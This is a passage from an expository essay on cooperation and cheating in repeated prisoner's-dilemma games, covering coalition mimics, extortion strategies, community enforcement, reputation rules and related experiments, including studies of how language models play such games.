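| 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

When the mimic plays a low number, the CloneBot copies it on the next turn, and the mimic claims the rest of the 5 points. The CloneBot then copies that large claim, and the mimic usually plays a number just high enough to bring the total to 6, so neither scores. Over the six turns, the mimic earns 12 points and the CloneBot 6, or 2 points a turn against 1. The mimic plays 3 on the last turn, the CloneBot copies it, and the cycle repeats.

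Honest cooperation would have earned each program 2.5 points a turn. The mimic gives up half a point a turn to make the CloneBot lose 1.5. This improves the mimic's position relative to the CloneBots only if there are fewer than three CloneBots per mimic, and outsiders gain on the mimic in any case. Multicore thought of this sequence only after entering, and judged that it would not have helped one mimic against eight clones.

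Before entering, Multicore considered a gentler version that alternates 0 and 5. In a match of 100 turns against a CloneBot that starts with 3, the mimic would get 250 points, the same as for cooperating, and the CloneBot would get 248. With 101 turns, the CloneBot would get 253. Multicore did not know whether the number of turns would be even or odd, so EarlyBirdMimicBot cooperated instead.

### Extortion

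In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player can take more than its share from almost any partner that keeps cooperating, and can fix the proportion in advance. Press and Dyson proved this in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (2012) for strategies based only on the previous turn. Each consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of that turn.

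Let *s*ₓ be the extortioner's average score per turn in a very long match, and *s*ᵧ its partner's. Mutual defection earns 1 point, so *s* − 1 is what a player gains over mutual defection. An extortioner with factor χ ensures that

*s*ₓ − 1 = χ(*s*ᵧ − 1),

whatever the partner does. With a factor of 3, the extortioner gains three times as much as its partner. One strategy that achieves this is in the table:

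| Previous turn (extortioner, partner) | Chance that the extortioner cooperates | Change from its previous move | Extortioner's gain minus 3 times the partner's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 | −2/13 | 2 − 6 = −4 |
| Cooperated, defected | 1/2 | −1/2 | −1 − 12 = −13 |
| Defected, cooperated | 7/26 | +7/26 | 4 + 3 = 7 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third column counts cooperation as 1 and defection as 0. After mutual cooperation, for example, the extortioner's expected next move is 11/13, a drop of 2/13 from its previous move of 1. Over a long match these changes must average zero, because the extortioner can't keep switching to defection without switching back. Every number in the last column is 26 times the number beside it, so the last column must average zero too, which is the promised relation. Press and Dyson derived it using the determinant of a matrix, so they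 call the wider family zero-determinant strategies.

If the partner always cooperates, the extortioner cooperates on 7 of every 11 turns. It averages 3.73 points and the partner 1.91. The partner can't do better by defecting, because anything that lowers the extortioner's gain also lowers the partner's. A longer memory doesn't help either. A greedier extortioner's gain is a larger multiple, χ, of the partner's, but this leaves the partner less reason to cooperate. As χ grows without limit, the partner's best score falls to 1.

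A mild extortioner is much harder to tell from a cooperator. With an extortion factor of 1.1, it cooperates on 96% of turns with a partner that always cooperates, and scores 3.08 to the partner's 2.89. Strategies with a factor of 1, which include tit-for-tat, have no such advantage.

Press and Dyson also simulated partners that changed their behaviour in small steps to raise their own scores. Against an extortioner with a factor of 5, every partner ended up with the highest score it could get, 1.59, while the extortioner got 3.94. Press and Dyson did not prove that this always happens. A partner who understands the strategy can refuse to cooperate until the extortioner offers better terms, but this works only if the extortioner is watching and can change its strategy.

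### Why extortion fails in a population

In Press and Dyson's analysis, an extortioner faces partners that adapt, but never another extortioner. In comments published with Press and Dyson's *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"* (2012), the game theorists Karl Sigmund and Martin Nowak pointed out that extortioners that succeed in a population multiply and increasingly meet each other. Two players cannot each gain three times as much as the other unless both gain nothing, so two extortioners end up defecting and score 1 each. An extortioner and tit-for-tat end up the same way, because tit-for-tat finishes a long match with practically the same average score as its opponent.

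With the factor of 3, extortioners can invade a pool of programs that always cooperate, but their share stops growing at 44%, when both types average about 2.5 points. Tit-for-tat scores 3 with itself and with unconditional cooperators, so it outscores the extortioners once there are more than four copies of it for every eleven unconditional cooperators. These figures assume matches long enough that the opening turns don't matter.

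In a tournament by Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin, for example, an extortionate strategy won many of its matches but had a low total score, while a generous relative of it won few matches and scored highly, according to Dyson's description in the same discussion. In Axelrod's tournament, the score decided the result. HARRINGTON was the only program among the top fifteen in his second tournament that ever defected first. When Axelrod let scores determine the next pool of programs, its share grew for about two hundred rounds, but it ran out of programs to exploit and was extinct by round 1,000.

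An extortioner can therefore do well as a single player against partners that adapt to it, or as a rare type among very forgiving programs, but it does badly once many others copy it. A group needs another way to protect its members from extortion in a single match, such as recognising the strategy statistically from its moves.

### Language models and the last turn

Language models have also played matches with known or likely ends. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) put models from OpenAI and Google into pools of 24 players alongside ten classic strategies, including tit-for-tat. Over five rounds, players' scores determined the makeup of the next pool. The models knew the payoffs, the moves so far and the chance (10%, 25% or 75%) that the match would end after each turn. Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku joined them in a final tournament.

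The models nearly always survived, but they played differently from one another. Google's Gemini models exploited cooperative opponents. OpenAI's kept cooperating even when it badly hurt them, and Claude was the quickest to restore cooperation after a defection. In nearly 32,000 written explanations, the models often considered how long the match would last and what kind of opponent they faced. In one explanation, Gemini gave the 25% chance of an early end as a reason to defect. Each tournament ran only once, so luck may account for some of the differences in survival. Matches could also end after any turn, so the models could not plan to defect on a known last turn.

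In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), every match lasted 15 turns, but the models saw only the number of the current turn. They cooperated on 89% to 95% of turns, right up to the end. Since they did not know that turn 15 was the last, their cooperation does not show whether they would have exploited a known ending. The first version of the paper mistakenly compared it with the mutual defection that theory predicts when players know the end, and a later version corrected this.

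*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) covers 25 models and 7,668 sequences of play in cooperation games of ten turns. Some models mostly cooperated even on the last turn, when no punishment could follow, and others defected throughout. Gemini 3 models came closest to the selfish player of 1982. Their written reasoning often mentioned trust and reputation up to turn 9, then shifted to strategy and defection on turn 10. This suggests that they valued reputation for what it would bring them, though it doesn't show that they planned to defect from the start. In similar experiments with people, 10% to 20% still cooperate on the last turn.

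Smaller models do not seem to time defection to the end of a match. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), a model with 32 billion parameters cooperated more when the end was uncertain than when it was fixed, by 1.8 to 3.3 tokens depending on how much randomness the settings allowed. But unlike people, it did not cooperate less on the last turn of a fixed-length match. It apparently associated a fixed end with less cooperation in general, without working backward from the last turn. Even smaller models behaved the same whether the end was fixed or not.

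## Why a group without communication cannot punish a mimic

A commenter on Mowshowitz's account of the 2001 tournament found it unrealistic that the mimics went unpunished. In real life, the commenter argued, the coalition would have noticed them and ganged up on them, but a single program can't send messages to its group. That is true, but messaging alone would not have been enough, because no CliqueBot ever had any information about the mimics to pass on.

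### What the CliqueBots could not see

A program in the Darwin Game chooses each move based on the earlier moves of the same match, sometimes with the help of chance. Suppose a mimic follows the coalition's instructions against every program that opens with 2, 0, 2. A CliqueBot that meets it sees the same moves, with the same probabilities, as it would from another CliqueBot. If CliqueBots retaliated against some pattern of moves, they would punish loyal members as often as mimics. A probe, a move designed to make members and mimics behave differently, would not help as long as the mimic's author knew the correct response.

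The mimic breaks the agreement only when it meets an outsider and cooperates instead of attacking. Only the outsider observes this, and its author has no reason to object, because the outsider scores more than it would against a CliqueBot. Even if a CliqueBot could observe these matches, it would carry no record of them into its next match, so it could not tell a mimic from a loyal member, since both open in the same way.

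The only punishment left was to attack programs that gave the handshake, loyal or not. Suppose each CliqueBot attacked a random tenth of them, and the victims answered with 3s, so that neither side scored. A match between two loyal members would fail if either attacked, which would happen 19% of the time. A match with a mimic would fail only 10% of the time, because the mimic never starts an attack. With eight loyal members and three mimics in a pool of thirty, each loyal member would lose about 0.15 points a turn, more than twice the mimic's loss of about 0.07.

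The students had far more information than their programs. The coalition's members quickly worked out from the first round's scores that three of them had broken the promise. They complained on the message board, but could not change their programs for the remaining 199 rounds. Mowshowitz guessed that if the class had played again, the students would not have trusted each other enough to form a coalition unless they found a way to enforce the promise outside the game.

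Punishing a mimic takes four abilities, and neither the programs nor the students had all of them:

| Ability | CliqueBots | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Observing the breach | No, it happens in matches against outsiders | Yes, indirectly, from the scores |
| Identifying the culprit | No, all members open alike | Yes, from the scoreboard |
| Passing the information on | No, nothing outlasts a match | Yes, on the message board |
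| Changing behaviour in response | Only to moves in the current match | No, the programs were fixed |

Giving the group one ability may achieve nothing if it lacks the others. Even if CliqueBots could have exchanged messages, they would have had no breach to report. If they had seen every move in the pool but not who made it, they would have known that somebody was cheating, but not whom to attack.

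### Punishment by contagion

Players who can neither communicate nor recognise each other can still punish ordinary defectors, although the commenter's remark suggests that they cannot punish any cheat. *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) showed that a community can sustain cooperation even if each member knows only their own experience.

In anonymous random matching, an even number of players pair off at random each period and play one turn of the prisoner's dilemma. They see their partner's move, but not who the partner is or what happens in other pairs. Unlike programs in the Darwin Game, they remember what they have seen. Each player cooperates until a partner defects, then defects against every later partner. Those partners start defecting too, so the punishment spreads. Economists call punishment of a cheat by players other than the victim community enforcement.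 Here, nobody has to know who the cheat was, because eventually everyone defects against everyone.

The process is easy to follow in a group of four, the size used in the experiment in *Cooperation Among Strangers Under the Shadow of the Future* (Camera and Casari, 2009). Mutual cooperation earned each player 25 points, and mutual defection earned each 10. A player who defected against a cooperator got 30, and the cooperator got 5.

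Suppose player 1 defects against player 2 in period 1. Both then defect in period 2. Four players can be paired in three equally likely ways. In one, players 1 and 2 meet again, and defection does not spread. In the other two, each meets a player who is still cooperating, and all four defect from period 3 on.

| Period | Chance that all four defect | Player 1's expected points | Points if player 1 had cooperated |
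|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 30.0 | 25 |
| 2 | 0% | 23.3 | 25 |
| 3 | 67% | 14.4 | 25 |
| 4 | 89% | 11.5 | 25 |
| 5 | 96% | 10.5 | 25 |

In the experiment, each period had a 95% chance of being followed by another. Player 1 would therefore expect about 239 points from defecting and 500 from cooperating. According to Camera and Casari, the threat is strong enough to deter defection if the chance of another period is at least 44%.

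*A Tractable Analysis of Contagious Equilibria* (Camera and Gioffré, 2014) gives a general method for calculating how long defection takes to spread to everyone. For four players, the average is two and a half periods. The number of defectors can at most double each period, so defection takes at least five periods to spread through a population of thirty.

### Why a victim might not retaliate

A threat deters only if the players would carry it out. In *Lecture 16*, Pei (2023) explains why they might not. A player who meets a defector in the first period believes that hardly anyone else is defecting yet. By continuing to cooperate, the player can slow the spread of defection and benefit from the remaining cooperation for longer. Retaliation is worthwhile only if the loss from cooperating with a defector outweighs the gain from slowing the spread. In Camera and Casari's groups of four it always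 does, but the necessary loss becomes implausibly large as the population grows.

Ellison (1994), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching*, solved this problem by making the punishment milder. In one version, everyone sees the same random number after each period. If the number is high enough, everyone returns to cooperation. Otherwise, the infected players keep defecting. A milder punishment gives players less reason to cooperate, but victims also lose less by spreading it.

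Ellison set the chance of an amnesty so that a player who has seen no defection is just willing to cooperate. A player who has seen one knows that the infection has begun, and since an extra defector does less damage when others are already defecting, that player prefers to defect. If the players are patient enough, this works for any prisoner's dilemma payoffs and any fixed population size.

Ellison also showed that the players don't need the random number. They can treat periods 1, 11, 21 and so on as one game, periods 2, 12, 22 and so on as another, and keep a separate record for each. A defection then has consequences only in its own game, whose next turn is ten periods away. If the chance of another period is always 99%, the chance of reaching that turn is about 90%, which weakens the threat in a similar way. Camera (2024) proposes another compromise, which combines direct punishment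 with a community sanction that comes and goes in cycles. It deters cheating less than permanent punishment does, but gives players more reason to carry it out.

All of this works only because, in the prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns more than cooperating whatever the partner does. Pei contrasts this with a game in which buyers decide whether to trust sellers. A buyer who has met one bad seller may gain nothing by refusing to trust the next, so the punishment does not spread. The Darwin Game has a similar problem, because the best reply to a 3 is a 2. Even players who remembered earlier matches might prefer to give in and play 2 once the punishment had become common.

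Contagion also starts only when a player who has been harmed responds by defecting. A mimic like David's gives neither members nor outsiders a reason to do so, because members who meet it see only cooperation and outsiders do better with it than with a CliqueBot.

### Messages made of moves

Contagion punishes everyone for one player's offence. But patient players can do much better, even without a separate means of communication. Folk theorems show that sufficiently patient players can reach almost any possible combination of average payoffs, as long as each player gets more than the others could hold them down to. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Anonymous Random Matching* (Deb, Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2019) proved that this remains true when nobody recognises their partners, keeps public records or sends messages. The players can do as well as if everyone's identity and moves became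 public after every period.

This only seems to refute the idea that a group without communication can't punish a cheat, because the players do communicate through their moves. One player at a time acts as the sender, on a schedule that everyone knows. In the prisoner's dilemma, the sender could send a 1 by defecting for a long stretch of periods and then cooperating for an equally long one, or a 0 by doing the reverse. Everyone else cooperates throughout, so a player reads a 1 after seeing defections only in the first stretch and a 0 after seeing them only in the second. Any other pattern counts as an error.

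If both stretches are long enough, everyone almost certainly meets the sender in each. A player who wants to falsify the message can add defections but cannot remove the sender's, so they can at most cause an error. The strategies deter this by punishing everyone when an error occurs.

A player who met the sender in every period of the first stretch would know that nobody else had received the message, and might be able to exploit that. The strategies therefore let some players, very rarely, jam the exchange by defecting continually. A player who sees an unbroken run of defections will then conclude that the exchange was probably jammed.

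The players use these messages to find out who cheated. After a long stretch of normal play, they pick one period at random and report what they did and saw in it. For example, suppose four players are checking whether player 1 defected:

| Player | Own move | Partner's move |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Cooperated | Defected |
| 3 | Cooperated | Cooperated |
| 4 | Cooperated | Cooperated |

Player 2 saw a defection that none of these three players made, so player 1 must have made it. The same kind of counting works for any number of players and any set of moves. Nobody knows beforehand which period the group will check, so the threat applies to every period.

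If the reports reveal a cheat, everyone defects for the rest of that block of play. In the next block, the strategies lower the cheat's payoff in particular by changing what each player has to do, even though nobody can recognise the cheat when they meet. For instance, players due a low payoff may have to cooperate in 99% of periods, and the others in only 95%. The strategies also make up for what the others lost through the punishment.

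The theorem assumes a fixed population of at least four members, in which every possible pairing can occur in each period and chance draws the pairings independently of earlier ones. The players remember their own experience, count periods from the same start and are all rational. The payoffs must allow the strategies to raise or lower each player's payoff separately, as nearly all payoffs do. The players must also be patient enough for the size of their population, which means extremely patient if it is large. Deb and colleagues wanted to know what is possible at all, and they consider their strategies far too complicated to describe real behaviour.

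So the broad claim about groups without communication is wrong, and the argument about the 2001 tournament needs a more precise premise: the CliqueBots could not punish the mimics because nothing from one match could influence another. They had no memory between matches and no count of rounds, so they could not have taken part in the theorem's scheme. Even with both, they would have needed reports from the outsiders who had met the mimics. In the theorem, everyone takes part and has a reason to report honestly, but an outsider's author would have had good reason to protect a mimic that cooperated with outsiders.

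### When some players always defect

The theorem also assumes that no player defects regardless of the consequences. Ellison had already pointed out that a single "crazy" player of this kind would ruin cooperation by contagion. In *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020) concluded that cooperation under anonymous random matching is impossible in a large population that may contain commitment types, players who always take the same action.

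In the model, each player is either rational or a bad type that always defects. The players know how likely each number of bad types is, but not the actual number. A rational player who starts to defect all the time looks like one more bad type. How easily the others can detect this depends on how much one extra bad type changes what they should expect to see.

Take a large population in which each player has the same small, independent chance of being bad, and in which there is one bad type on average. From a rational player's point of view, the probabilities are:

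| Number of players who always defect | If this player follows the equilibrium strategy | If this player always defects |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0% |
| 1 | 37% | 37% |
| 2 | 18% | 37% |
| 3 | 6% | 18% |
| 4 or more | 2% | 8% |

Switching to constant defection moves each probability down one row. The detectability of the switch, Δ, is the sum of the decreases in probability across the rows. Here only the probability in the top row decreases, so Δ is 0.37. Statisticians call this measure the total variation distance between the two columns.

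Sugaya and Wolitzky call the distribution of bad types smooth if Δ approaches zero as the population grows. The distribution is smooth, for example, if each player has an independent 1% chance of being bad, whatever the population's size. An artificial example of a distribution that isn't smooth is one where everyone knows that the number of bad types is even. One extra defector would make the number odd, so Δ would be 1.

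Their main lemma compares the payoffs of rational and bad players. Let *q*(*n*) be the probability that *n* of a rational player's opponents are bad. Let *R*(*n*) and *B*(*n*) be the average payoffs of a rational player and a bad one when the population contains *n* bad types, on a scale from 0 to 1. In every equilibrium,

Σ *q*(*n*) *R*(*n*) ≥ Σ *q*(*n*) *B*(*n*) − Δ.

So rational players can't do much worse than bad ones when Δ is small. The proof takes three steps:

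1. In equilibrium, a rational player cannot gain by switching to constant defection.
2. If *n* of the others are bad, a player who switches makes the number *n* + 1 and earns *B*(*n* + 1). On average, the switch therefore brings Σ *q*(*n*) *B*(*n* + 1).
3. This is the bad type's average payoff with every probability moved by one row. Since payoffs lie between 0 and 1, moving the probabilities lowers the average by at most Δ.

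The theorem follows because a defector always earns more than a cooperator in the same period. Let *c* be the smallest possible difference. If rational players cooperate in a fraction γ of periods, bad types earn at least *c*γ more than they do. But the lemma limits this lead to Δ, so γ can be at most about Δ/*c*. When no bad types exist, there is nobody to compare the rational players with, and allowing for this case raises the limit to

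γ ≤ Δ(1 + *c*)/*c*.

Cooperation approaches zero as Δ approaches zero. The theorem also covers other games in which a player who takes a certain action always earns more than anyone who takes a different action at the same time, as long as the bad types take that action.

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, *c* is about 0.2 in a large population, so rational players can cooperate in at most 6Δ of periods. The theorem then gives these limits:

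| Expected number of bad types | Δ | Maximum cooperation by rational players |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | No limit |
| 6 | 0.16 | 96% |
| 100 | 0.04 | 24% |
| 600 | 0.016 | 10% |

If the players expect one bad type, the lemma has implications for payoffs, but with these numbers it does not restrict cooperation. The theorem severely restricts cooperation only when the players expect about a hundred bad types, which may still be a tiny fraction of the population.

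Making the players more patient does not help, because the limit does not depend on how much they value the future. This does not contradict the folk theorem of Deb and colleagues, which assumes there are no bad types and fixes the population before making the players as patient as necessary. They suspected that part of their result would still hold with a few bad types.

The theorem holds even if everyone learns after each period exactly who did what, because players still choose their moves without knowing whom they are facing and so cannot treat known defectors differently. They could punish the whole population whenever they saw an extra defector, but the number of bad types varies anyway. If the punishment were severe enough to deter a rational player, they would very often impose it when no rational player had cheated. The argument fails if players recognise their partners before choosing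 a move, because each can then stop cooperating with those who have cheated them.

### Hiding among defectors and hiding among cooperators

In Sugaya and Wolitzky's model, partners see every defection but can't tell whether it comes from a rational player, who would respond to punishment, or a bad type, who wouldn't. If the population were certain to contain no bad types, a single defection would show that a rational player had deviated. A mimic like David's instead passes as a cooperator, so its partners in the group see nothing wrong, even if they are certain that the group has never had a mimic before.

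The theorem itself therefore does not rule out a group punishing mimics. Its conclusion also depends on defection always earning more than cooperation, but mimicry does not always earn more than loyalty. A loyal CliqueBot outscores a mimic once FoldBots are common enough.

The lemma is more useful here because Sugaya and Wolitzky extend it to commitment types that follow any repeated-game strategy, including a mimic's. Suppose a large group expects to contain a varying number of mimics, and payoffs depend only on how many players follow each strategy. In equilibrium, loyal members then can't get much lower payoffs than mimics. If they did, a loyal member would gain by becoming a mimic, because one more mimic would hardly change how the group behaves. So if mimics get higher payoffs, the group cannot keep its members loyal by threatening to punish everyone.

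The lemma applies to groups that can see some overall result of the mimics' behaviour, so it has little bearing on the 2001 tournament, where programs could not respond at all to a breach in another match. One extra mimic raises a pool's average score only slightly, and a group that saw only this average would have to tell that rise apart from ordinary variation in the number of mimics and outsiders. The 2001 scoreboard was much more informative because it gave a separate result for each student's program.

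### Strangers in the laboratory

Duffy and Ochs (2008), in *Cooperative Behavior and the Frequency of Social Interaction*, ran 28 sessions with 344 people at the University of Pittsburgh, most of them in groups of 14. Two players who both cooperated earned 20 cents each, and two who both defected earned 10 cents each. A player who defected against a cooperator got 30 cents, and the cooperator got nothing. After each period, the game had a 90% chance of continuing. Under these conditions, Kandori's contagion could in theory have sustained full cooperation among strangers.

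In Duffy and Ochs's experiments, people who kept the same partner throughout a game cooperated more as they gained experience, while cooperation among anonymous strangers fell towards zero. Both groups had started out much the same. When a group was switched from fixed partners to strangers partway through a session, its cooperation broke down immediately. Telling people what their current partner had done or earned in the previous period made little difference.

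In some sessions, Duffy and Ochs also asked people how many of the 13 others would have to cooperate before they would do so themselves. Depending on the session, between 21% and 50% said they would never cooperate. Nearly all the rest would cooperate if enough others did, and half of these needed at least eight.

These answers concerned a single turn, so they do not prove that anyone would always defect in a repeated game. Even if a third of the players did, Sugaya and Wolitzky's theorem would still allow the others to cooperate in about 83% of periods. The fall towards zero must therefore have other causes, and one is probably the thresholds. With five unconditional defectors among 14 people, each of the other nine can have at most eight fellow cooperators. Anyone who requires more than eight will defect, which leaves too few cooperators for some of the rest.

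Camera and Casari found much more cooperation in their groups of four. Their experiment involved 160 people at Purdue University, with different conditions for different groups:

| What the players could see or do | Cooperation |
|---|---|
| See only their own partner's move | 59.5% |
| See everyone's moves, without names | 58.6% |
| See only their partner's move, and pay 5 points to take 10 from the partner | 74.2% |
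| See everyone's moves, with names | 81.5% |

In the most restricted condition, cooperation rose from 55.2% in the first two games to 66.5% in the last two. Camera and Casari suggest that their results differ from those of Duffy and Ochs because their payoffs rewarded cooperation more, their games lasted longer on average and their groups were smaller. The experiments differed in all three ways, so the comparison cannot show how much each mattered.

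People cooperated no more when they saw everyone's moves without names than when they saw only their partner's move. In theory, the extra information should have helped. If all players defect as soon as they see a defection anywhere, punishment doesn't have to spread from pair to pair, so the chance of another period needed to sustain cooperation drops from 44% to 25%. But people apparently disliked punishing those who had done nothing to them.

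In theory, the option to pay to punish a partner should not have raised cooperation, because a selfish player gains nothing by punishing someone unknown. It did anyway, perhaps because victims could hurt the person who had just cheated them. A mimic's partner in the group has no such occasion to punish.

Larger groups can also make defection easier to deter if more people meet at once. Duffy and Xie (2016), in *Group Size and Cooperation among Strangers*, kept the population at 12 and varied how many people played together in each period. In a group of six, a defection reaches five others immediately, so contagion spreads faster than it does in pairs. When the chance of another period is 90%, the threat of contagion can deter defection in pairs only if the immediate gain from defecting is at most 70% of what a player earns under full cooperation. In groups of six, the limit is 85%. As this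 calculation suggests, people cooperated more in groups of six than in pairs.

Speed matters only if somebody notices a breach and decides to respond, and Camera and Casari's results suggest that players may not respond when someone else was cheated. Players who could see names and complete histories could have punished people for cheating others, but the average player defected mainly against people who had cheated them personally and tended to ignore what a partner had done in other matches. A mimic that treats its fellow members well could benefit from this habit even in a group that knows exactly what it does elsewhere.

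## What identities, messages and records make possible

Mowshowitz told the commenter that he planned to write about how to deal with MimicBots in a more realistic situation, but he does not seem to have published an answer. His later essay series, *Immoral Mazes*, is about competition and life inside large organisations. But economists have worked out much of what a group gains when its members can recognise each other, talk, or look up how a partner has behaved.

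### Names without messages

In *Communication and Community Enforcement* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2021), players meet at random to play the prisoner's dilemma, but they recognise and remember their partners. Each player has a small, independent chance of being a commitment type who always defects. Everyone plays often, but the population is so large that any two players rarely meet again.

If the same players met often, names would be enough, because victims could stop cooperating with those who had cheated them. But a cheat who will hardly ever meet the victim again loses almost nothing when the victim stops cooperating. Other players must join in the punishment, so they must learn who cheated. They can't punish everyone instead, because the commitment types would constantly trigger that punishment.

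Without messages, players can pass on what they know only through their moves, and a move in the prisoner's dilemma has just two possible values. Reporting on thousands of players therefore takes thousands of periods. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove a limit on how much one player's behaviour can affect what another player sees. Let ε be the chance that a player is a commitment type (at most one half), *N* the number of players and *k* the number of moves that somebody has seen, including their own. If an average member of the population always defects instead of playing as a rational player would, the probabilities of what that observer has seen change by at most about

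√(*k* / (ε*N*)).

With a million players and ε at 10%, the limit is about 3 percentage points after 50 periods and reaches 100 after 50,000. Until then, other players can hardly treat a constant defector differently from a cooperator, so a player does better by defecting. As the population grows faster than the players' patience, the average payoff in every equilibrium falls to that of mutual defection.

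### Messages before each match

Sugaya and Wolitzky then allow cheap talk, which is messages that have no direct effect on payoffs and that the receiver cannot verify. Each player keeps a blacklist of people they believe have defected against a rational partner. Before choosing their moves, partners exchange blacklists and add the new names to their own. They defect against anyone on their list and cooperate with everyone else.

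The number of players who know about a cheat can double every period. In a population of a million, the news takes at least 20 periods to reach everyone, while the cheat would meet the same victim only about once in a million periods. The news spreads almost as fast if the cheat refuses to pass it on. Contagion is just as quick, but players learn from it only that somebody has defected, whereas with a blacklist they know who did and can shut out the cheat while they go on cooperating with each other.

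The messages must be detailed enough to convey a yes-or-no verdict on a sizeable fraction of the population. A small fixed set of messages, such as "trust" and "don't trust", would not support cooperation in a very large group.

These blacklists are close to an equilibrium but not exactly one, because some players could gain slightly by departing from them. One reason is that a player who punishes a cheat would also end up on the blacklist. The group can prevent this by listing only players who defect against someone who cooperates. A harder problem arises if a player happens to learn that almost everyone is a commitment type. Cooperating with the few rational players is then no longer worthwhile, and players also start to doubt whether their partners still consider cooperation worthwhile.

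Sugaya and Wolitzky solve this with more complicated strategies. All rational players cooperate in the first period, which reveals that they are rational, and keep cooperating only if they learn that enough others did the same. If a player defects because this news never reached them, the others work out what that player had heard and excuse the defection.

The same strategies give players no reason to lie. Every report includes the names of those who passed it on, as in "Ann heard from Ben that Carl defected in period 5." Players judge Carl using only reports that did not pass through him. Both partners in a match can report on it, so neither can change the group's beliefs about it alone. A player's own future payoff also does not depend on whether the group rewards or punishes the person the report is about.

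These safeguards work against one liar at a time, but two partners who collude could agree on a false account of their match. The model also assumes that commitment types lie if it helps them but do not set out to hurt others. Sugaya and Wolitzky left open the case of malicious types.

A mimic like David's would stay off such a blacklist, because only outsiders could report it and they benefit from its cooperation. The argument for honest reporting does not apply to these outsiders, since it holds only for people with no stake in what happens to the player they report on.

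### Why rewards can fail where punishment works

*Bad Apples in Symmetric Repeated Games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2022) shows why rewarding loyal members can fail in a large group that probably contains some commitment types, even if the group can identify its members. In one example, each member works or shirks. Working lowers the worker's own payoff but benefits everyone else. Members can also send each other money, but one cent of every dollar is lost in transit.

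A member who shirks and pays no rewards still benefits from the others' work, so this member always does better than the group's average. The others can reward each other, but these payments only move money among them and cannot raise their average. As in anonymous groups, one more such member hardly changes how the group behaves, so a rational member gains by becoming one. In a large enough group, almost everyone therefore shirks, even if everyone can see who does what.

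Fines solve the problem because they can push a shirker's payoff below the average. Rich employers whom everyone knows to be rational can also solve it if they pay the workers with their own money. In the prisoner's dilemma with known partners, refusing to cooperate with a defector has the same effect as a fine, because the other players still cooperate among themselves. If everyone sees all the moves and is patient enough, the rational players can keep cooperating.

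Refusal stops working if cooperation also helps bystanders too much. Suppose a player who helps loses 1 point, gives the partner 3, and gives everyone else *X*. By Sugaya and Wolitzky's formula, the limit for *X* is half the difference between 3 and 1, or 1 point. Above this limit, even a player whom nobody helps directly does better than average, and cooperation collapses.

The coalition's attack on outsiders resembled the work in the first example, so payments between members would not have made loyalty worthwhile in a large coalition. Excluding the mimics might have made it worthwhile, but only if the members could identify them.

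### Rules for judging a record

With a public record, players don't need to pass on blacklists, but they still need a rule for judging what it shows. The 2015 draft of *Observations on Cooperation* reviews two well-known rules. Under image scoring, which Nowak and Sigmund proposed in 1998, a player defects against partners who have defected too often. Punishing a cheat therefore damages the punisher's own record. Under good standing, which Robert Sugden described in 1986, players lose their good name only if they defect against someone who has one. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) mentions a stricter kind of rule that also counts cooperating with a defector as bad.

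| What a player did | Image scoring | Good standing | Stricter rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defected against someone with a good name | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Defected against someone with a bad name | Bad | Good | Good |
| Cooperated with someone with a bad name | Good | Good | Bad |

If the coalition of 2001 had kept records and given every outsider a bad reputation, image scoring would have rated the loyal members as bad for attacking outsiders and the mimic as good. The good-standing rule would have rated both as good, and only the stricter rule would have exposed the mimic.

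Both good standing and the stricter rule require information about a partner's earlier partners. According to the same draft, people in experiments cooperate substantially more when they can see a partner's past moves, and somewhat more still when they can also tell whether a defection was justified. But judging this takes effort, and many people look only at the moves.

### When a sample of past moves is enough

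In the published version of *Observations on Cooperation*, Heller and Mohlin ask when players can sustain cooperation by looking at a few of a partner's past moves, drawn at random from the whole record. The population is very large, and a small share of players are commitment types, who follow various fixed strategies.

The effect of seeing a partner's past moves depends on whether defecting gains more against a cooperator or against a defector. With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, it gains 2 points against a cooperator and 1 against a defector. In games like this, everyone ends up defecting, however many past moves the players see. A partner with many defections on record will probably defect again, so a player gains less by defecting against that partner than against one with a clean record. Players are therefore more willing to cooperate with frequent defectors than with cooperators,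 and a player who always defects does best.

If defecting gains more against a defector than against a cooperator, observing two of a partner's past moves is enough to sustain cooperation. Players cooperate with a partner whose sample contains no defections and defect against one whose sample contains two or more. After seeing a single defection, they defect some of the time.

Other kinds of record change the condition. The table assumes that players see at least two of their partner's past matches.

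| What players see of each past match | Full cooperation is possible if | With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 |
|---|---|---|
| The partner's move | Defecting gains more against a defector than against a cooperator | No: 1 is less than 2 |
| Only whether both cooperated | Defecting against a cooperator gains less than half of what the cooperator loses | No: 2 is more than half of 3 |
| Both players' moves | The same | No |
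| The partner's move, but only if the other player cooperated | Always | Yes |

A record of whether both players cooperated fails to sustain cooperation because punishment spreads. A player gains 2 points by defecting and loses 3 each time a partner defects in return, so every three defections must lead to two in return, on average, to cancel the gain. But a match in which either player defects counts as a failure on both players' records, so every three failed matches lead to four new ones on average, and the failures multiply.

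If a record leaves out moves against defectors, punishing a defector never harms the punisher's record. A group that wants to deter ordinary cheats may therefore do better by leaving those moves out. But the same record would make David's program look perfect, because it cooperated with everyone who was willing to cooperate.

### When honest cooperation sometimes fails

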